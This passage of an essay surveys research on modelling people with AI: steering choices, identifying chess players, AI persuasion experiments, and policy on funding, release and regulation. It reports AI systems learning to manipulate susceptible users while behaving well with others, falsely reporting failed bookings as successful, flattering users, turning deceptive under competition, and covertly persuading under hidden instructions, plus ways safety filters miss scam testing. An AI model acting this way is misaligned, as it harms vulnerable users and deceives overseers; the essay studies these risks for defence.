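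The organisers, Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025), concluded instead in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* that designing the rewards with a quantitative model was the most successful approach. The two papers may be ranking different entries, since the competition had one track for schedules fixed in advance and another for rules that reacted to each person. Together they suggest that a detailed model helps someone steer people's choices, but that a good hunch can be enough.

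It is unclear how well such results carry over to ordinary life. The participants had little to lose. With the hand-written rule, those who divided their choices fairly evenly found 28 rewards on average and the rest found 24.6, a difference of about three cents. The system also controlled everything that happened in the game, and nobody was there to offer a second opinion. Even between simulated and real people, the effect fell from 76% to 70%. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a review of real attempts to influence people through small changes in how options are presented. After correcting for unpublished failed studies, the reviewers estimated that the average effect was close to zero.

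Some evidence comes from more realistic tasks. Other researchers modelled how people combine an AI's recommendation with its explanation, then altered the explanations to push people towards particular decisions. The changes worked, and people often didn't notice anything odd.

Dezfouli and colleagues trained their system on a simulated person because training it on real people would have taken too long. A large company whose website has millions of visitors may not need a simulation, because it can experiment on the visitors directly and keep whatever works. A model of people is probably most useful to someone who can't run that many trials, such as a fraudster who has only one chance with each victim.

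Models can also help detect steering. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues reanalysed this kind of manipulation using networks with only four internal units. They propose fitting such a network to each user's records and looking for changes outside the normal range. They also found that people's behaviour beforehand predicted how easily they could be steered, with an absolute correlation of 0.60, and that 36% resisted. Measuring that behaviour could help a regulator protect the most susceptible people or help a manipulator find them.

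### Recognising a player from their moves

Knowing who people are makes it easier to pick out those who are susceptible, or to combine what someone does on several websites. Research on chess shows that people's decisions can reveal their identity. Chess programs normally look for the best move, but Maia, a neural network developed by Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues, predicts the move that a person at a particular level will make. The researchers later made versions for individual players, and could identify an anonymous player by checking whose model best predicted the moves.

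McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, then trained a network for identification itself. It turns each game into a list of 512 numbers. Training makes the lists for one player's games more alike and the lists for different players less alike. The average over a player's games serves as a profile, and the program compares two profiles a and b like this:

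similarity = sum of (aᵢ × bᵢ) / (length of a × length of b)

If each profile had only two numbers, an anonymous player at (3, 1) would have a similarity of 0.99 with a candidate at (2, 1) and 0.60 with one at (1, 3), so the program would choose the first candidate.

The researchers gave the program 100 games by an anonymous player and 100 by each candidate. They compared it with a simple method that only recorded which five moves a player made at the start of the part of the game under study:

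| Candidates | Part of the game | Simple method | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,844 online players | All of it | 93% | 98% |
| 2,844 online players | From move 15 | 24% | 86% |
| 41,184 online players | From move 15 | 8% | 54% |
| 2,157 top-ranked players | From move 15 | 4% | 31% |

Random guessing among 2,844 players would be right about 0.04% of the time. The network identified players whose games it had never seen in training as accurately as those it had trained on, so people can be identified even if none of their data was used to train the model.

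The first row also shows that identifying players does not always require an account of how they think. Players memorise their favourite openings and repeat them, so a record of five moves per game is enough to identify most of them. The network is needed for later positions, where players have to make new decisions.

Predicting a person's moves and recognising the person turned out to be quite different tasks. Among 400 players, the individual prediction models identified the right player 55% of the time, while the network trained to tell players apart did so 95% of the time. This makes sense because a move that almost everyone would make improves a prediction score but doesn't help identify who made it. A company could therefore have a poor model of what its users will do next and still recognise them easily.

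These figures assume that the anonymous player is one of the candidates. Investigators often can't be sure of that, and if the player isn't among them, a program that always picks the closest match will identify the wrong person. The method also needs quite a lot of games, although it did reasonably well with ten known ones. Players can make themselves harder to recognise by changing their openings. When the researchers split a player's games by whether White began with the king's pawn or the queen's pawn, the two profiles differed on average as much as those of two different people.

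McIlroy-Young and colleagues chose chess partly because few people would be harmed by having their chess accounts linked, but they warn that the same approach could apply to sequences of decisions in other areas, such as driving or the movements of a mobile phone. Someone who wanted to keep two accounts from being linked would need to know which habits identify them, and most people don't.

### Does knowing the individual help to persuade them?

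A program that can build a profile of someone might also use it to choose arguments that will persuade that person. Francesco Salvi and colleagues tested this in 2025 with 900 people, who debated either another person or GPT-4 online. Some opponents received a few facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation.

With those facts, GPT-4 raised the odds that a participant would agree more with its side by 81% compared with a human opponent. In other words, when one of the two was more persuasive, it was GPT-4 about 64% of the time. Without the facts, GPT-4 had no clear advantage over people. Human debaters didn't clearly benefit from having the facts. The result suggests that personalisation can matter, but the estimate is imprecise, and the data are consistent with an increase in the odds of anywhere from 26% to 161%.

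A much larger experiment led by Kobi Hackenburg, published later in 2025, tested 19 language models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Giving a model information about the person it was talking to added less than one percentage point to the change in that person's opinion. Training models specifically to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. The most effective instructions were to provide a lot of information.

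The larger experiment is better evidence about how much a few personal facts usually help an AI persuade someone. But one of its training methods also relied on a model of people, because it used a second AI model to predict which of several possible replies would be most persuasive. That model learned what persuades people in general, and this helped more than knowing whom the AI was talking to, so the experiment does not show that models of people are useless for persuasion.

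Neither experiment tested an assistant with access to months of private conversations. Such conversations might reveal that someone is lonely, in debt or easily flattered, which could be far more useful than their age and how they vote. The small effect of personalisation therefore applies only to basic profiles, and we don't know how much a detailed one would add.

AI can already out-persuade experts without one. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI systems and people argue for British policies in text conversations that typically lasted about 14 minutes. The human persuaders included winners of a persuasion tournament and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions. The debaters chose the topics, had three weeks' notice and could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far each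 group moved opinions on a 100-point scale, compared with an unrelated chat:

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During coaching, the debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but their gain in persuasiveness was too small to be statistically reliable.

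The AI's main advantage was how much it could write. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

The AI also changed what people did. In the last experiment, it raised more than three times as much money for a children's charity as professional canvassers did. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in experiments with 19,145 people that leading language models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

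Someone who changes their mind after hearing good reasons has used their judgment, so persuasion isn't manipulation merely because it works. But nobody can check 1,800 words of claims in fifteen minutes. In the 2025 experiment led by Hackenburg, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. An AI that persuades people by producing false claims faster than they can check them is exploiting a limit on human attention, even if it has no information about them as individuals.

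### Covert persuasion over eight weeks

People in these experiments had agreed to discuss an issue. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a chatbot secretly tries to persuade people during ordinary use. They built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 people to use it. After giving participants four weeks to get used to the service, the researchers randomly assigned them to an ordinary chatbot or one with hidden instructions. For eight weeks, the second chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever it could bring the subject up without arousing suspicion.

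The covert campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation in a survey experiment moved them by 0.36, roughly ten times as much. The researchers had chosen a topic on which they expected people to be easy to persuade, so the choice of topic does not explain the small covert effect.

The chatbot had little opportunity to influence people because most people rarely talk to a chatbot about anything that leads naturally to basic income. In a laboratory game, by contrast, the system can influence every choice. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to persuade people openly to have much effect, which regulators and customers would notice more easily.

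This is reassuring about secret political campaigns of this kind, but less so about subjects that users bring up themselves. Someone who asks a chatbot which phone to buy, or whether to leave a partner, gives it the opportunity that was missing in the experiment. Even a shift as small as the covert one could matter if a company caused it in hundreds of millions of people before a close vote, though a small change in opinion won't always change someone's vote.

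### Manipulation that nobody asked for

In all these experiments, someone told the system to influence people. An AI can also learn to manipulate because its training rewards approval. Marcus Williams and colleagues showed this in 2024 by training language models on feedback from simulated users. The models played roles such as booking assistant or companion to someone with personal problems. Some learned to encourage harmful habits when the user seemed to want encouragement, or to claim that a booking had succeeded when it had failed.

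The most worrying result was that even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible to manipulation and rewarded it, models learned to recognise and manipulate those users while behaving well with almost everyone else.

An example with invented scores shows why training can lead to this. Suppose everyone rates an honest reply 6, while the susceptible 2% rate a manipulative reply 10 and the other 98% rate it 2.

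| Strategy | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Be honest with everyone | 6.00 |
| Manipulate everyone | 2.16 |
| Manipulate only the susceptible 2% | 6.08 |

Training favours the third strategy, provided the AI can tell who is susceptible. If it finds all the susceptible users but also mistakes more than about 2% of the others for them, it would do better to be honest with everyone. In this example, a more accurate model of users makes manipulation worthwhile for the AI.

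Such behaviour is also easy to miss. An auditor who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none that involve a susceptible user. Williams and colleagues tried adding safety training and using other language models to filter out bad conversations. This helped in some cases, but in others the models learned subtler forms of manipulation.

Their users were simulated, so the experiment can't show how often this happens with real people. A milder problem soon occurred with real users. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to flatter users and encourage their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that limited flattery. There was no evidence that the model had singled out susceptible users.

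Later that year, Myra Cheng and colleagues studied the effects of such flattery on 1,604 people. Those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering AI became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. But they also rated its answers more highly and trusted it more. A developer who trained an assistant on those ratings would therefore reward it for flattery that makes users' conflicts worse.

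Competition may add to the pressure to deceive. In 2025, Batu El and James Zou trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% rise in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in votes came with 22% more disinformation, even though the researchers had told the models to be truthful. The simulated audiences were also language models, and real people may be better or worse at spotting lies.

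Simulated users could also help developers find the problem before release. Developers could give some simulated users particular weaknesses, such as an addiction or a need for praise, and compare how the assistant treats them with how it treats other users, instead of reading a random sample of conversations. The test would need to use weaknesses that were not in the assistant's training.

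## How should human-modelling research be funded, published and released?

A simulated user with a gambling problem can show a developer that an assistant exploits gamblers, but it can also help someone train an assistant to exploit them. Almost any useful model of people has some harmful use, so the existence of one is a poor reason to reject a project. It makes more sense to ask what the project would add to what people can already do. Five questions help:

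- Is it a theory of people in general or a model of named individuals? A bad model of someone can cost that person a job, and a good one can help others deceive them.
- Does it explain or only predict? Manipulators mostly need predictions, while explanations help scientists, and engineers who face new situations.
- Will it produce a finding or a model that others can run? Turning a paper into a working system takes skill and time.
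- Does it use recorded data, or does it try things on people and keep whatever works? A system that experiments on people can get better at influencing them with every trial.
- Would companies do the same work anyway? If so, stopping a public project prevents little harm.

The questions about release and live experiments deserve the most attention because mistakes there are the hardest to undo. A researcher can release a withheld model later, but can't take back weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Prediction alone is less worrying, since a network that predicts choices between laboratory gambles is of little use to a fraudster.

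### Three cases

| | RSA experiment | Open-weight behaviour predictor | Simulator of a particular person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it models | Listeners in general | Many people, from short profiles | One identifiable person |
| Main result | An explanation | Predictions | Predictions, and perhaps messages in the person's name |
| What others receive | A paper and an equation | A model anyone can run | Depends on who controls access |
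| Contact with people | One short experiment | None after training, unless a user adds it | Often repeated |
| Would companies do it anyway? | Probably not | Mostly | Yes, if they have the data |

The RSA experiment is the easy case. Frank and Goodman used one answer per participant and published a one-line equation. The equation might help a seller find a true statement that misleads customers, but sellers could do that long before it was published, and a general-purpose language model would help them more. A funder can support such work and expect the researchers to publish everything except the participants' identities.

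HumanLM-Opinion, which simulates how people comment on personal dilemmas, is harder to judge. Stanford SNAP released its weights in February 2026 under a licence that allows commercial use, and supplies a few lines of code for running it. Other researchers can therefore check the results and test assistants against the model, but anyone can also use it to try out scam messages.

According to the model card on FriendliAI, the developers gave adversarial prompts to HumanLM and to the model it was built on, to test whether the new training had weakened the original safeguards. But a fraudster wouldn't need to ask the model for anything unsafe. They could have it play the victim, show it a hundred versions of a message, and send real people the version that worked best on it.

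A better test would measure how much the simulator helps with persuasion. Researchers could choose one sales pitch with the simulator and another with an ordinary language model, then test both on consenting participants. Suppose 20% of people accept a pitch written without help, 22% accept the one chosen with the ordinary model, and 23% accept the one chosen with the simulator. The simulator then adds three percentage points over no help, but only one over the ordinary model. Researchers would need about 27,000 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference, but about 1,200 for a five-point difference. A university group could therefore at least test for a large effect before releasing a model.

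Simulators of particular people carry the greatest risk. *HumanLLM* (2026), for example, presents a model that predicts individual users' actions and inner thoughts and mimics their writing style. Someone could use such a model to impersonate a person to their relatives, or to rehearse a conversation with that person until they find an approach that works.

Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals’ Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* (2025) describes the best-known project of this kind. Researchers led by Joon Sung Park interviewed 1,052 people, with their consent, for about two hours each, then used a language model to answer questions as each of them would. The simulations matched people's survey answers 85% as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later. For someone who repeated 80% of their answers, the simulation would get about 68% right.

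Park and colleagues offered open access to combined responses on fixed tasks, but required a review for access to individual responses on open-ended tasks. Combined figures protect people's privacy only if users can't compare overlapping groups. For example, if 61 people in a group of 100 agree with a statement, and 60 of the remaining 99 agree when one person is left out, then that person agreed.

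In 2026, the company humans& relied on staged access and safety filters for Persimmon, its user model. Staged access lets a developer monitor early users and cut off those who abuse the model, which is impossible once the weights are public. Filters offer weaker protection because they can block a request to write a scam, but a request to pick the friendliest of 20 messages to a lonely pensioner looks like ordinary customer research.

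People can't fully protect themselves by revealing little, either. Choi notes that people often restrict personal information for privacy, and treats the missing information as a problem for the simulator to overcome. To the extent that Choi's training method works, withholding information protects people less.

### Would companies do it anyway?

Companies have far more money for human-modelling research than academic funders do. The company humans& launched with $480 million, and Aaru, which also simulates people, was valued at nearly $1 billion, according to the start-up newsletter Newcomer. The $480 million is 3,200 times what the Future of Life Institute recommended for Tenenbaum's project on cooperation, though not all of it is for modelling people.

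Park's research also led to a company, Simile. It raised more than $300 million in 2026 and hopes eventually to simulate all eight billion people, according to Turing Post. According to ZenML's *Building Digital Twins at Population Scale*, Simile's clients share records of how their users behave, and the company runs randomised experiments in which people buy things from an online shop and actually receive them. Few universities could get such data. The experiments show what changes people's behaviour, which both honest forecasters and manipulators need to know.

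Some predictions about people need little specialised research. In *A Description is Worth a Million Clicks*, Cruz, Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues gave GPT-5 a person's past reviews and descriptions of items, then had it predict what the person would like. On data from Amazon and Goodreads, it did about as well as a standard recommender system trained on roughly a million interactions. Someone without access to a company's records could therefore learn a lot about a stranger's tastes from public reviews, though they would need to know much more to deceive that person.

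Ordinary AI assistants also collect information that could be used to model individuals. Hornstein mentions in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that ChatGPT remembers details about its users and Claude Code takes notes on their preferences and feedback.

Funders who turned down a proposal for an academic behaviour predictor would therefore do little to slow the companies. They could make more difference by paying for research that explains behaviour, which companies have less reason to pursue, and for independent tests of the companies' models.

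### How one safety fund treated the concern

Kumar and Garrabrant published their case against human models, *Thoughts on Human Models*, in 2019. The Long-Term Future Fund supports work on risks to humanity's future, and its *August 2019* (2019) explains 13 grants worth $415,697 without applying their argument to any of them. It links to their piece once, in an addendum about academic writing, as an example of an appropriate level of formalism.

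That is weak evidence that the fund rejected the argument, because none of the 13 applicants proposed to build a model of how people think. Two of them, Sören Mindermann and Joar Skalse, are known for work on why it is hard to infer what people want. But Mindermann's grant was extra income during a doctorate on AI strategy, and Skalse's was for studying machine learning.

The fund gave $36,635 to support Chris Chambers, who promotes registered reports, a format in which journals accept a study before the researchers collect the data. Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, considered which fields would advance faster as a result, and judged that faster progress in psychology and sociology would probably reduce the risk of global catastrophe. The write-up quotes an argument that better social science could make society wiser before more dangerous technologies arrive.

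Funders have to look at what each project would produce, because a theory of memory and a model that finds gullible customers would both count as progress in psychology. Habryka may still be right about psychology as a whole.

The fund also supported work closer to defence. Jess Whittlestone received $75,080 for research on AI policy, and suggested studying how microtargeting, or tailoring political messages to narrow groups, might affect democracy. Whittlestone had co-written a paper on how to release research that others could use to make fake media. Habryka called the paper a fine first step, but worried that AI researchers might end up with the kind of obstructive ethics boards Habryka saw in medicine.

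### Twins and shadow twins

Consent and controlled access protect the people Park's team interviewed, but not someone who doesn't know that a simulation of them exists. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues, June 2026) proposes rules for both situations. It defines a cognitive digital twin as a computational representation of a specific person's thinking that changes with new data and either predicts what the person would do or acts for them. A "shadow twin" is one built without the person's knowledge or meaningful consent, for example from purchased data or workplace monitoring.

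In Bonagiri and colleagues' main example, a mental health clinic simulates how a patient called Diego would react to possible treatments. The clinic might learn that a blunt message would make him feel ashamed, and avoid sending it. A company with the same model could exploit his shame, and an insurer could use it to estimate whether he will keep up his treatment. The researchers therefore want regulators to treat dual use as the default rather than as an exceptional case of misuse.

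They also want regulation to apply when a model can influence people, however accurate the model is. Suppose a shop has 1,000 customers. Half of them have a 40% chance of buying something after seeing message A and a 10% chance after seeing message B, and the other half have the reverse chances. If everyone sees message A, the shop makes 250 sales. A model that picks the better message for each customer only 70% of the time raises this to 310. A model that forecasts total sales perfectly, but doesn't identify which message works better for each customer, leaves it at 250.

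Accurate predictions can also mislead an institution. Bonagiri and colleagues describe a system that correctly predicts missed appointments but attributes them to low motivation when the cause is unreliable transport.

High-risk uses, such as healthcare, employment and political persuasion, would require separate consent for collecting data, modelling someone's thinking, running simulations, intervening and sharing the results. Institutions would have to keep logs, label messages that a digital twin wrote and submit to independent review. People could dispute a model's conclusions without having to prove a technical error. They could also retire an outdated twin, or refuse to have one without losing access to work or care.

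These rules would suit Diego's clinic, which knows who he is and already keeps records. They would do less about shadow twins, because people can't dispute a model they don't know exists. Regulators would have to find such models by inspecting the organisations likely to have them.

A hospital can also afford an independent review more easily than a small research group can. The strictest rules should therefore apply when someone plans to act on a simulation of a real person. Bonagiri and colleagues' definition fits this approach, since it covers a model of people in general only when someone uses the model as if it revealed a specific person's mind.

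### Rules on manipulation

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a choice that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans harmful systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

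The harm can be difficult to establish. The covert chatbot that argued about basic income hid its purpose, which looks deceptive, but it hardly changed anyone's opinion. Even where it did, a slightly different view of a policy may not count as significant harm. A chatbot that persuaded a lonely user to hand over their savings would be a much clearer case.

The Act also exempts AI built and used solely for scientific research, and its ban covers systems that manipulate people, not every model that could help someone plan manipulation. Bonagiri and colleagues argue that existing law often applies too late. A political campaign could test arguments on shadow twins of voters without ever making a formal decision about them. EU data protection law gives people rights to see, correct and erase their data, but an inference stored in a model is much harder to correct than a wrong address. A patient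 who agrees to the use of their medical records has not necessarily agreed to a simulation of how they think.

Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to assess the risks of harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control from their most capable models. Harmful manipulation here covers AI that could strategically distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. The assessments apply to models with "systemic risk", which the EU's AI Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 calculations. A small simulator would usually fall below that threshold, however well it predicted people.

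Leading AI laboratories have disagreed about whether manipulation belongs among the most severe risks. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework and left it to other policies, such as restrictions on political campaigning. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Anthropic's 2025 thresholds covered weapons and automated AI research, while its usage policy prohibited influence operations.

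A threshold commits a company to testing for a dangerous ability, ideally before release. Usage rules work only if the company notices violations, and they are hard to enforce once weights are public. Now that AI can out-persuade elite debaters, the case for testing before release is stronger than it was in 2025.

### Who gains from openness?

Secrecy makes it hard to tell whether a danger is real. In the 2019 write-up, Habryka complained that people working on biological risks were reluctant to share details, so outsiders couldn't evaluate their reasoning and might believe things mainly because others did. Research on manipulation could have the same problem. If only companies have good models of people, everyone else will have to rely on their claims about how easily their products can influence users.

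Restrictions could also hold back useful work. In *Towards a science of human simulation*, Althoff says that simulating individuals could misrepresent or exclude people, but could also empower underrepresented voices and allow safety tests tailored to a person.

Withholding a model's weights hinders fraudsters and also auditors who want to test an assistant, but it hardly affects a large platform that can experiment on its own users. Reviewing requests for access can let auditors in and keep fraudsters out. Researchers could publish theories, methods and average results as usual, and release models that predict people in general after testing whether they give manipulators much extra help. Simulating identifiable people should require their consent, and access to the simulations should require review. Funders should not pay for systems that learn to influence people who haven't agreed to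 take part in a study.

Developers shouldn't run these reviews alone. A company like humans& has a commercial reason to admit partners who might improve its model and turn away auditors who might show that the model helps manipulators. An outside body should therefore be able to grant auditors access even when the company objects.
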